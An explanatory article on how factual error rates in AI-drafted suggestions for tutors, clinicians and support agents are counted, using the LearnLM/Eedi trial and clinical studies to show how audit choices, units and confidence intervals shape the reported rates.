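# Factual errors in AI suggestions shown to professionals during live work: how they are counted and how much they matter

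## How live suggestion tools work and what counts as a factual error

Some tools built on large language models (AI systems that generate text from a prompt) write for professionals while they work. As a tutor chats with a pupil, a clinician sees a patient or a support agent answers a customer, the tool drafts the next message or offers advice. That text is a *suggestion*, or *draft*, which the professional may send, edit, replace or ignore.

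Language models sometimes make false statements in the same fluent prose as true ones, so people who run these tools want to know how often the suggestions are wrong. Published rates vary too widely to help much on their own. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for hallucinations, the usual word for model output that the source material doesn't support. Different models and tasks presumably explain part of that range, but two teams could also report very different rates for the same drafts, because an error rate depends on when they count, what they count as an error, and what they divide by.

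### From the conversation to the recipient

LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, drafted chat messages for maths tutors on the British learning platform Eedi during a seven-week trial in 2025. A qualified teacher supervised each of its sessions and decided what the pupil saw. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes the process in enough detail to follow a single message through it.

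When a pupil on Eedi's platform gets the first question of a study unit wrong, the platform alerts the tutors on call and one of them opens a chat. Software then assembles a prompt for the model, LearnLM. The prompt contains the question, the pupil's wrong answer, an explanation of the right one and the misconception Eedi has linked to that mistake, along with instructions to keep the message short and not to give the answer away. LearnLM returns a draft, which the tutor reads and then approves, edits or replaces before Eedi sends the message. The pupil's screen looks the same whether or not the model helped write it. Over the trial, the tutors sent 2,691 of 3,617 drafts unchanged.

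In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied another kind of tutoring tool, which makes suggestions only when the tutor presses a button. The software then replaces names with placeholders, sends the ten most recent chat messages and the lesson topic to OpenAI's GPT-4, and displays three suggestions, each following a different teaching strategy. The tutor can pick one, edit it, ask for a new version or choose another strategy. Tutors who had the button used it in 599 of 2,014 sessions, so most sessions had no suggestions to check for errors.

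AI Consult is a clinical tool at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. It comments on the clinician's notes and decisions during a visit, giving warnings and proposed actions that the patient never sees. The record system calls the model each time the clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Each call returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician does not have to change the decision.

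Patient-message tools are built into the inbox where clinicians answer patients' written questions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that the tools in live use in American hospitals were mainly in record software made by Epic. The model drafts a reply, and the clinician starts either from that draft or from a blank page (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*).

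### Four points at which to count

A researcher can count errors among all the suggestions the model *drafted*, among those the professional was *shown*, among those that someone *sent*, or among those that somebody *acted on*. The four rates will rarely agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient-message tool drafts replies to a thousand messages:

| Counting point | Suggestions | With a factual error | Error rate |
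|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| Shown | 300 | 12 | 4.0% |
| Sent | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Acted on | 40 | 1 | 2.5% |

The rate rises at the second step because clinicians in this example open drafts mostly for complicated messages, where the model does worse. It falls at the third because they correct or discard most of the wrong drafts they see. It then rises slightly, based on a single case, because patients act on only some replies. Every figure in the last column is correct, and so is a fifth, 0.2%, which is the two errors that clinicians sent divided by all thousand drafts.

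The gaps between these points can be large. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals at a New York health system. The software drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that got no response, and overall the staff used 19.4% of the drafts. An error count over everything the model wrote would mostly describe text that no patient received. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) started with 246,588 message threads from Stanford Health Care and ended with 146,681 sets of patient message, draft and clinician's final reply. It dropped any thread that lacked one of the three, so a draft to an unanswered message cannot enter the count. Two hospitals using the same tool, with the same faults, could therefore report different error rates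 "per draft" because they counted different drafts.

During its rollout, Penda ran AI Consult in what it calls shadow mode for clinicians who did not have access to the tool, logging each response and displaying none. This is a good way to learn what the model would have produced without clinicians' reactions affecting the output, but a wrong suggestion can't mislead anyone because no clinician sees it.

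"Shown" is also ambiguous. The LearnLM tutors dealt with every draft one by one, so for them the first two points are the same. In AI Consult, a yellow bell appears on the screen whether or not the clinician opens it, so a mistake behind an unopened bell could be counted as shown or not shown. Tutor CoPilot displays three suggestions at a time, and if the tutor sends one, the other two count as shown but not sent.

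How much professionals change a draft before sending it depends heavily on the setting. Eedi's tutors left about three quarters of the drafts untouched, so an error they failed to notice would usually go out word for word. In a hospital pilot by Afshar and colleagues (2024), which Hu and colleagues summarise, clinicians used just 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Errors may still have survived there, because an edit is poor evidence of a correction. A clinician can trim the greeting and leave a wrong dose, or remove the model's mistake and add a new one. Only a statement-by-statement comparison of the draft with the sent message can show which errors remained.

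The last point is the hardest to observe, and who acts depends on the tool. With AI Consult, it is the clinician. Penda tracks a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final response in some category was still red. Korom and colleagues say a high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and chose not to follow them. None of these explanations establishes whether the alerts were right. Suggestions can also arrive too late to change much. Some Penda clinicians were used to typing up a visit afterwards, when the patient might already have gone to collect the medicine. With a message to a patient, it is the patient who acts, and the message log records nothing after the message is sent.

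### What a factual error is

A *factual error* is a statement in a suggestion that is false about the world, the case at hand, or what someone said in the conversation. Suggestions can go wrong in other ways, and the table gives an invented example of each kind of fault.

| Kind of fault | Example | Factual error? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood about the world | "The highest common factor of 12 and 18 is 3." | Yes |
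| Misreading of the case or conversation | "You said the pain began last week," to a patient who wrote "yesterday". | Yes |
| Omission | A reply recommends ibuprofen to a patient on a blood thinner and does not mention the risk of bleeding. | No; a separate count |
| Bad advice | "See how you feel in a fortnight," in answer to new chest pain. | No |
| Poor tone | "As I have already explained," to a child who is close to giving up. | No |

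Faults outside the definition can still be serious. The advice about chest pain contains no false statement, but it could do more damage than anything else in the table. The kinds of fault are kept separate because people need different evidence to detect them. A reviewer can check a claim about the world in a reference book, but needs the conversation or the record to catch a misreading, because the sentence may be plausible on its own.

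To identify an omission, raters need a view of what the suggestion should have contained. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), researchers drew up themes that a good reply to a patient should contain, based on real exchanges, consultation with physicians and nurses, and theory about clinical communication. They note that the themes from theory may be missing from real replies because clinicians lack the time. A draft could therefore match ordinary practice and still fall short of the ideal, so the number of omissions would depend on which standard the raters used. Omissions are also easy to overlook because a reviewer has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is present, as O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking.

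Real drafts can be hard to classify. Eedi's tutors flagged five LearnLM drafts as factually wrong, and the LearnLM Team label one a mathematical error, one a language error and three hallucinations. The hallucinations are plain misreadings, such as a draft that asked for "those three numbers" where the tutor changed three to two. The language error was a stray Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence about triangles, which is a defect but not a false statement, so it would not count under the definition above. In the mathematical error, the draft asked whether the pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. If the pupil had written 3, as the correction suggests, the model misreported the pupil's answer rather than making an arithmetic error.

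The same trial has a much larger set of borderline cases. The team put 33.6% of the tutors' edits, roughly 310 drafts, under "factual or contextual clarity" without treating them as errors. In their example, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in context, and the tutor changed this to ask how many students were in the class. LearnLM's question was worse but contained nothing untrue. A stricter rater might count some of the 310 drafts as errors, and just five would double the count.

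Elsewhere researchers draw the line in other places:

- *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* keeps three tallies, for inaccuracies, hallucinations and clinically relevant omissions.
- A simulation with 20 primary care physicians had two kinds of error in its test drafts. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) gives them as "objective inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions", so a draft with no false sentence in it could still be an erroneous one.
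- In a study of answers to eye patients by Tailor and colleagues (2024), which Hu and colleagues also cover, the word was "inappropriate", and it took in unsuitable recommendations, incorrect information and missing information alike.

The headline results of Penda's study concern diagnostic and treatment errors made by clinicians. Independent physicians rated the documentation of each visit, not the text that AI Consult produced, so the percentages describe the quality of care rather than how often the suggestions were wrong.

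### Choosing the unit

An *error rate* is the share of examined units found to contain an error. The unit might be a sentence, a whole suggestion or a session, and the choice can change the rate by a factor of ten or more.

If raters check 100 clinical notes of 20 sentences each and find 30 wrong sentences spread over 25 of the notes, the error rate is 1.5% per sentence (30 of 2,000) but 25% per note (25 of 100). A tool that seems nearly always right when errors are counted by sentence can therefore still get one in four patients' records wrong.

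The same error rate per sentence can produce different error rates per note. If each sentence independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, a note of *n* sentences contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.015 and *n* = 20, that gives 26%, close to the invented example. But errors often cluster, since one misunderstanding can make several sentences in a row wrong. Thirty wrong sentences could all fall in two notes (2% per note) or in thirty different ones (30% per note), and the rate per sentence would be 1.5% either way.

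Error rates per sentence and per suggestion are nearly the same for chat messages to pupils, which are often a sentence or two long, but they diverge for long clinical notes. A model that pads its drafts with harmless true sentences will lower its error rate per sentence without correcting anything.

The same arithmetic applies to visits. Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day and its system makes over 8,000 model calls, so a typical visit involves about eight. If 1% of responses were wrong, and the errors were independent, nearly 8% of visits would include a wrong response. The sentence is a sensible unit for comparing two prompts, but clinicians and patients would want to know the chance of an error anywhere in the note or visit.

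The 1.47% at the bottom of the published range is a rate per sentence. It comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study in *npj Digital Medicine* by employees of Tortus AI, who were testing prompts for the company's own product. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 turn transcripts of primary care consultations into clinical notes, in eighteen experiments with 25 transcripts each, for a total of 450 notes. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two doctors assigned to each. They compared every sentence of a note with the transcript and marked it as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. They also marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note had left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

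They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, which is the 1.47%, and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%. It is tempting to put the two side by side and say that omissions were a bit more than twice as common. They have different denominators, though. Per note there were 0.42 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, a ratio of nine to one. The omission rate is also low partly because its denominator takes in every sentence of the conversation, including those that no doctor would write down. (The doctors graded each fault as major or minor as well, and a larger share of the hallucinations came out as major.)

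Based on the published totals, at most 162 of the 450 notes, or 36%, contained a hallucination. One experiment, in which the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations, and those were in at most 25 notes. The other 137 were in at most 137 notes. The true share is probably lower than 36%, because errors cluster, but it could be many times 1.47%.

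The doctors counted a sentence as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, whether or not it was true, so a "hallucination" here is not always a factual error. Asgari and colleagues divide the 191 hallucinations into 82 fabrications, 56 negations (the note contradicts a clinically relevant fact), 33 cases of mixing up unrelated topics and 20 of unsupported causation. A note that blames a patient's cough on smoking when nobody in the room made that connection counts as unsupported causation, even if smoking is the cause. This rule is reasonable for a medical record, which is supposed to document what happened, but it would be strange for a maths tutor's message, because a good hint usually contains something nobody has said yet.

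The 1.47% rate is also an average over eighteen quite different experiments. One used notes written by clinicians for comparison, and another tested whether the model could repair a deliberately bad note. With a structured prompt, the model produced 9 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 54 when the fact-extraction step was used. The model was the same in both cases, so the sixfold difference came from how the team used it. All eighteen experiments took place outside live care, so the study gives an error rate only for drafts and doesn't show how many errors would remain in the notes clinicians sent.

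## Which suggestions get checked, and how errors are missed

The doctors who checked notes for Asgari and colleagues read all 450, sentence by sentence. A team that studies a tool in live use may have thousands of suggestions to check. Unlike those doctors, it also has a log of what the professional did with each suggestion, and the obvious place to start is with the ones that somebody changed. If the team checks only those, its count leaves out any wrong suggestion that the professional approved unchanged.

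The LearnLM trial is a good case to work through, because the team published its procedure and printed every error it found. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives the result as five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%. (The unrounded figure is 0.14%.)

### How the LearnLM team found five errors

The tutors approved 2,691 drafts without changes and edited or rewrote the other 926. The team then worked through the log in this order:

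1. The researchers counted the outright approvals.
2. For each of the 926 changed drafts, they calculated the edit distance, which is the number of single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the message the tutor sent.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, gave every edit a first code for its apparent purpose. It processed 30 to 50 pairs of draft and sent message at a time.
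4. Two researchers reviewed these codes and refined them into a codebook.
5. Two expert tutors went through the pairs to validate the codes. As part of the coding, tutors flagged anything harmful or factually wrong.
6. One researcher reviewed the coding decisions for consistency.
7. The team grouped the codes into themes and searched the coded drafts for harmful or erroneous content.

After the first step, the procedure covers only the 926 changed drafts. In the Results section, the supervising tutors review "the corpus of edits and re-writes", and in Appendix E the coding covers "every modified draft". No step in the procedure involves rereading the 2,691 approved drafts to look for errors, but the team divided the five errors by all 3,617 drafts.

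| Tutor's action | Factual error | No factual error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited or rewrote the draft | 5 | 921 | 926 |
| Approved it unchanged | not examined | not examined | 2,691 |

An error that a tutor missed during the session could be counted only if the tutor changed something else in the same draft, such as an emoji, and a reviewer then noticed the mistake in the unchanged part. None of the five errors was found this way, because the tutor had already dealt with each one.

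Dividing by the 926 drafts that people searched gives 0.54%, about four times the published rate. That isn't the model's error rate either, because tutors presumably changed wrong drafts more often than right ones. The trial does support a minimum of five drafts, out of 3,617, containing what the team counted as a factual error. If the reviewers recognised every error in the changed drafts, the true number is five divided by the share of wrong drafts that tutors changed. If tutors changed 90% of the wrong drafts, the total is five or six and the published rate is about right. If they changed 50%, it is 10 drafts, or 0.28%, and if they changed 20%, it is 25 drafts, or 0.69%.

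There are reasons to think the tutors caught most of the errors. They were qualified teachers reading short messages about school maths, and they had been told to revise each draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves. But they were working live, often with more than one pupil. In the survey after the trial, 82.4% of them picked "supporting multiple students at the same time" as LearnLM's most useful feature. Errors do survive approval in other kinds of work. O'Kane and colleagues cite research on clinical notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The LearnLM trial didn't measure *s*, so its data can't distinguish an error rate of 0.14% from one several times higher.

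The finding that no draft was harmful comes from the same search and has the same gap, although a tutor is probably less likely to approve a harmful draft than one with a wrong digit.

### What the public heard

The team's own wording obscures which drafts were checked for errors. Its Results section begins with an audit of "the full corpus" of drafts, which is accurate in that the researchers recorded what the tutors did with every draft. In a press release that Business Wire carried on 11 November 2025, Eedi described "a full audit of all AI-generated messages" in which 0.1% contained any factual inaccuracy. Google states on its LearnLM page that 0.1% of "all messages" contained factual errors and gives no method. A reader of either statement would reasonably assume that someone had checked the approved drafts.

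No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a largely favourable commentary from an organisation that works on assessing pupils' writing, later treated 0.14% as the model's own error rate. The post multiplies it by 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week and 35 weeks to get about 12 errors per pupil per year if no human were supervising. The calculation is sensible to attempt, but the 0.14% counts only the errors that tutors noticed. If they noticed only half the wrong drafts, the result would be about 25 errors a year. The post also says that the supervisors edited the errors out before pupils saw them, which is true of the five in the table but unknown for the approved drafts.

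### The five errors and the 311 borderline edits

The five drafts are worth seeing together, with the size of each correction.

| What was wrong in the draft | Tutor's change | Edit distance | Team's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether the pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2 | 2 became 3 | 1 | Mathematical error |
| Contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle" | Deleted the word | 3 | Language error |
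| Referred to "three numbers" | "Three" became "two" | 4 | Hallucination |
| Told the pupil they had answered "Certain" | "Certain" became "Impossible" | 9 | Hallucination |
| Gave the value of the pupil's new answer as 0.3 | 0.3 became 0.5, and the tutor rewrote the question that followed | 59 | Hallucination |

The first correction changed a single character. The team's headline approval figure of 76.4% covers drafts that tutors sent unchanged or with only one or two characters altered, so it includes one of the five known errors. (Eedi's press release gives 82.3% for the same measure and doesn't explain the difference.) The team says that edits this small were nearly always to emojis, which is probably right, but in maths changing one character can change the answer.

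Misreadings like the last three are hard to spot out of context. Taken alone, the fourth draft sounds fine: a pupil has chosen "Certain", and the tutor asks what a probability of 0.9 says about how likely an event is. A reviewer can tell it is wrong from the tutor's correction or the pupil's earlier messages. The reviewers of the 926 changed drafts could see the corrections. An approved draft has no correction, so an auditor would need to read the whole conversation and the question, which would take longer.

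KRDO, an American news outlet, reported "five hallucinations", but the team gave that label to only three of the five errors. The stray Chinese word falls outside the definition used here, and excluding it leaves four errors, or 0.11%.

A much larger uncertainty comes from the 311 or so edits that the team put under "factual or contextual clarity". They are not all errors, but the category's name puts factual and contextual problems together, and the total moves a good deal with small changes in where the line falls:

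| What counts as a factual error | Drafts | Share of 3,617 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's five, without the Chinese word | 4 | 0.11% |
| The team's five | 5 | 0.14% |
| The five, plus one in fifty of the clarity edits | 11 | 0.30% |
| The five, plus one in ten of the clarity edits | 36 | 1.0% |

The last two rows are hypothetical, and the real share may well be zero. The 311 edits don't set an upper limit either. The team coded each edit by its primary motivation, so if a tutor corrected a number while also moving a bored pupil on to the next question, the edit could be counted under pacing, the largest category at 44.3%. An independent reader could settle the matter by checking the changed drafts against a written definition of a factual error, but the other 2,691 drafts would still be unchecked.

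### Edits and rejections as a stand-in for errors

Counting every approved suggestion as right and every changed one as wrong would take less work than reading them all, because the log already records how the professional responded to each one. Applied to the LearnLM trial, this rule gives an error rate of 25.6%, compared with the 0.14% that the team reported.

*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) examines why operators reject a model's suggestions. The researchers work at T-Tech, where a model proposes the next step in a customer support case, such as clicking a button, sending the customer a message or closing the chat. The operator accepts the suggestion or does something else. The researchers took all 9,370 suggestions that operators rejected over four days and sorted them into seven groups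 by what the model had proposed and what the operator did instead. Annotators read 100 randomly chosen cases from each group in full context and noted why the operator had rejected the suggestion. The researchers then used the proportions in these samples to estimate how common each reason was among all the rejections.

By this estimate, 43.2% of the rejected suggestions were model errors and 37.2% were acceptable. Another 6.9% were due to system limits, such as a text-only model being unable to see a picture the customer had sent. The remaining 12.7% were various rare cases. Operators rejected acceptable suggestions because they wanted softer wording, preferred to make an optional check first, or followed a different but permitted route through the procedure. Counting every rejection as an error would give 9,370 errors, but the annotators' judgments imply about 4,050. The shares are approximate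 because each group's figures come from only 100 cases.

Many of the 4,050 wouldn't be factual errors either. The team's list of common failures includes opening the wrong screen, closing a chat before the work was finished and answering only one of a customer's several questions. The list also includes confident claims without supporting evidence, as one of several kinds of poorly written text.

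How often people reject a suggestion also depends on its type. T-Tech's operators accepted 86.73% of proposed clicks but 50.81% of proposed messages to customers. Some of that difference may reflect accuracy, but operators may also reject an accurate message because they dislike its wording. A company that compared two tools by their rejection rates could therefore prefer one just because it wrote fewer messages.

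The annotators examined only rejections, so the study has no estimate of how many accepted suggestions were wrong. The same row is empty in the LearnLM table. To save time, the system could also, without an operator's approval, carry out steps that the company classed as non-critical. The log recorded acceptances and rejections only for critical steps, so an error in a non-critical step would not appear as a rejection.

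These gaps affect models trained on the log. Borovkov and colleagues used the acceptances and rejections to train a second model that decides which actions can go ahead without a human. They set its threshold so that operators would have accepted a target share of the actions it approved, such as 90%. If operators regularly accept a certain kind of mistake, this model will learn to approve it. The team recognises that the signal is noisy and recommends graded labels, such as "acceptable with minor edits". These would help when operators reject acceptable suggestions, but not when they accept wrong ones without noticing.

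Edits to clinical notes are just as mixed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, compared drafts with final notes from 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine. The drafts came from AI scribes, tools that listen to the visit and write it up. The researchers coded 713 edits. Most concerned clinical content: 40.0% touched on tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% on symptoms and 27.3% on medications, while changes of terminology or tone were much less common. (One edit could have several codes.)

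The codebook's examples of changes to clinical content include edits that may not have corrected an error. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to 500 mg, which looks like the repair of a mistake. In two others, "cramping" became "cramping at night" and "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy". Those two drafts may have been true but less specific than the clinician wanted. Guo and colleagues list factual discrepancies as one of the five main types of edit, alongside adding specialist detail and reorganising the text, but they don't give a separate count of false statements. They also drew their sample from notes that clinicians had edited, so it couldn't include an error in a draft that went into the record unedited.

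Professionals also add to suggestions they consider accurate. The teaching assistants interviewed for *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) generally found the AI's comments on student essays accurate, but several still added hints before sending them. One added a note pointing the student to the type of good in an economics question.

The clearest mismatch between editing and errors comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians' average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The ear, nose and throat specialists edited more than most of their colleagues, changing a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. Yet they reported no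 problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated for errors, while the family doctors gave some of theirs less than half marks. This is good evidence that heavy editing can go with drafts that the editor considers free of errors, but weak evidence about specialties, because there were only three ear, nose and throat specialists and the rated drafts were not necessarily the ones with editing data.

### Audits that include the approved drafts

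To estimate how many suggestions are wrong, an auditor has to check some of those the professional approved, but not all of them. Suppose Eedi kept its five errors from the changed drafts and had someone check a random 500 of the 2,691 approved ones. If that person found two errors (an invented figure), each sampled draft would stand for about 5.4 approved drafts, so the two would represent about 11. Adding the five gives 16, an error rate of 0.44%. An estimate based on two drafts has a wide margin of uncertainty, but every draft had a chance of being included. In this trial, the team could also have checked all 2,691 approved drafts, which would take one person about 45 hours at a minute each.

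The Davis pilot partly did this. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days, which was meant to cover most of the day's notes, so drafts could be rated whether or not they had been edited. The physicians rated 356 of 7,545 drafts and reported hallucinations in 41 of the 356 (11.5%). In the separate editing data, physicians had left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged, and an audit of edited notes alone would have missed them. The 11.5% is a rate per clinical note, so it isn't comparable with LearnLM's 0.14% per chat message.

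Physicians in the pilot rated drafts from their own visits from memory, typically about four hours afterwards, so a doctor who missed a wrong detail when finishing the note could easily miss it again. Most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and the researchers don't know how the unrated drafts would have compared. They suggest that future studies use several reviewers and check the drafts against transcripts of the visits.

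T-Tech also audits random samples, but of finished chats. Each day its quality department draws 400 chats from each slice of its traffic, and trained evaluators score them blind from 0 to 100, deducting points for misinformation, among other things. The audit covers accepted suggestions, because their text is part of the chat. It doesn't give an error rate for suggestions, since a score for the whole chat doesn't separate the model's text from the operator's.

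#### Keeping the auditor from knowing what the professional did

Knowing what an experienced tutor did with a draft can bias an auditor, because approval suggests the draft is fine and a correction shows what was wrong with it. To prevent this, approved and changed drafts can be mixed together, with the tutor's decisions hidden. For a chat tool, the auditor would see the draft and the question and conversation that came before it, but nothing after it, because the next message would reveal the tutor's decision.

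*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with blinded scoring at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for the same 50 cases, first unaided and then by editing a model's draft. Three other physicians scored the unaided note, the raw draft and the edited note, which appeared in random order under the labels A, B and C. On a five-point scale for correctness, the raw drafts averaged 4.45 and the edited notes 4.38. The difference is small, but it is another reason not to assume that an edit is a correction.

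The scorers might also have learned to recognise the model's version despite the blinding, because the same 50 drafts appeared six times, once for each physician who had edited them. When the researchers counted only the scores each scorer gave on first seeing a case, the drafts and the edited notes no longer differed significantly in correctness. That could be because recognition had biased the later scores, or because the smaller set had less power to detect a difference.

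Song and colleagues also checked all 50 drafts for errors directly, independently of the physicians' edits. They found six omissions and one confabulation, or invented content, in which the draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced left it in. An audit that counted only corrections would therefore have found one case of invented content if any of those five had been the only user, and none if the least experienced physician had been, even though the drafts were the same.

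#### Estimating what the auditors missed

Auditors also miss errors, but if two of them read the same drafts without conferring, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose auditor A finds 20 errors, auditor B finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 20, so B seems to catch about 60% of errors. If B's 15 are 60% of the total, the total is 25. Together they found 23, which leaves about two that both missed. In general, if A finds *a* errors, B finds *b* and they share *m*, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*.

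Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A found it, which is seldom quite true. A and B both tend to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the estimate is best read as a minimum. It is also unstable when there are only a few errors, because one more or one fewer in the overlap can change it a lot.

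Two readers can both miss the same error. Asgari and colleagues assigned two doctors to every note and had a senior clinician settle disagreements, but an error that neither doctor flagged would not cause a disagreement. To estimate how many errors both readers missed, researchers have to keep each reader's list as it was before any discussion.

In a supervised tool, the professional's live corrections can serve as the first list. Suppose a blind auditor reviewed all 3,617 LearnLM drafts and found eight factual errors, including four of the five that tutors had corrected. The estimated total would be 5 × 8 / 4, or ten. By the same estimate, tutors would have caught about half the errors, since they had corrected four of the auditor's eight. One audit would therefore give both the error rate and the missing share *s*. The estimated total would probably still be too low, because mistakes that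 tutors overlook in a busy session are likely to be hard for auditors to spot too.

Another approach is to plant errors. Before the audit, someone slips a known number of false statements into copies of the logged drafts and records where they are. If the auditors find 30 of 40, they are catching about 75%, and if they also find 12 genuine errors, the true number is probably nearer 16. Because the audit takes place after the work, no pupil or patient ever receives the planted text. (Planting errors in suggestions that professionals see tests the professionals instead, which is a different experiment.)

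The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. For LearnLM, they would be misquoted answers and miscounted numbers in messages that otherwise read well. An auditor who catches 40 out of 40 obviously wrong sums may still miss a draft that misquotes "Impossible" as "Certain". Including drafts already verified as correct also helps, because an auditor who knows there are errors to find may start to see errors that aren't there.

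Eedi has since had an opportunity to fill in the empty row. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a follow-up trial with about 1,200 pupils, 750 of them in two groups tutored by a supervised model. According to Eedi's *Launched*, a human tutor again reviews, edits or rejects every message. The registered outcomes are a standardised maths test and three shorter measures of learning, and do not include an error rate for the drafts. If the platform logs drafts and tutors' decisions as it did in 2025, a blind audit of the approved messages would need only a few weeks of some auditors' time.

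## Turning a count into an error rate

If the LearnLM team had checked all 3,617 drafts and five was the true number of errors, we would know that the error rate for those seven weeks was 0.14%. But a school deciding whether to use the tool would want to know how often the model makes errors in general, and five errors give only a rough estimate of that. In another seven weeks of similar sessions, the same model could easily have made two errors or eight. A *confidence interval* gives the range of underlying error rates that are reasonably compatible with the count.

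### Limits around a small count

The standard choice for rare errors is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a count of 5 in 3,617, the 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.32%, so the upper limit is seven times the lower. The upper limit is the error rate at which five or fewer errors would occur in only 2.5% of trials of this size. A model with that rate would make about 12 errors in an average trial. The lower limit is the rate at which five or more errors would occur in only 2.5% of trials, and a model with that rate would average between one and two errors per trial.

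McGrath and Burke (2021) give the formula for a 95% confidence interval in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*. For *x* errors in *n* items, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters *x* and *n* − *x* + 1, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*. A spreadsheet with a beta function can calculate both limits.

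Many textbooks start with a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate. For the LearnLM count it gives 0.02% to 0.26%, which is too low at both ends. The formula puts the same margin on each side of the estimate, but a count of five is more likely to come from a rate well above the observed one than from a rate equally far below it. The formula fails badly when there are fewer errors. McGrath and Burke calculated that for a true rate of 0.1% and 600 items, a 95% Wald interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time. This is because more than half of such samples contain no errors, which makes the interval zero to zero.

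Anglin (2026) compared the methods by simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* and also found the Wald interval the least reliable of the formulas. The exact interval always contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, but was a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, did nearly as well and was narrower. For the LearnLM count it gives 0.06% to 0.32%, close enough to the exact interval that the choice between them hardly matters here.

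### When the count is zero

The LearnLM team also reported no harmful drafts among 3,617, but the true rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* independent drafts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of almost exactly 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 3,617 drafts, the upper limit is about 0.08%, or one harmful draft in 1,200.

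Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, and said it holds for more than about 30 patients. The rule gives a one-sided upper limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong on that side. The exact two-sided interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher, at about 3.7/*n*, or 0.10% for the LearnLM drafts. Reports should state which limit they use.

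Treating an upper limit as an estimate can also overstate the rate. Drug regulators use the rule to assign a frequency to side effects that nobody saw during the trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that a model's error rate is very low. An auditor who read 500 drafts by a model with an error rate of 0.14% would have an even chance of finding no errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same calculation for safety tests, in which researchers try to provoke an AI model into harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand has a 59% chance of getting through a test of 520 prompts without giving one. If the rate is one in a hundred, the chance is only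 0.5%. Passing the test is therefore good evidence against a 1% rate but poor evidence against a 0.1% rate.

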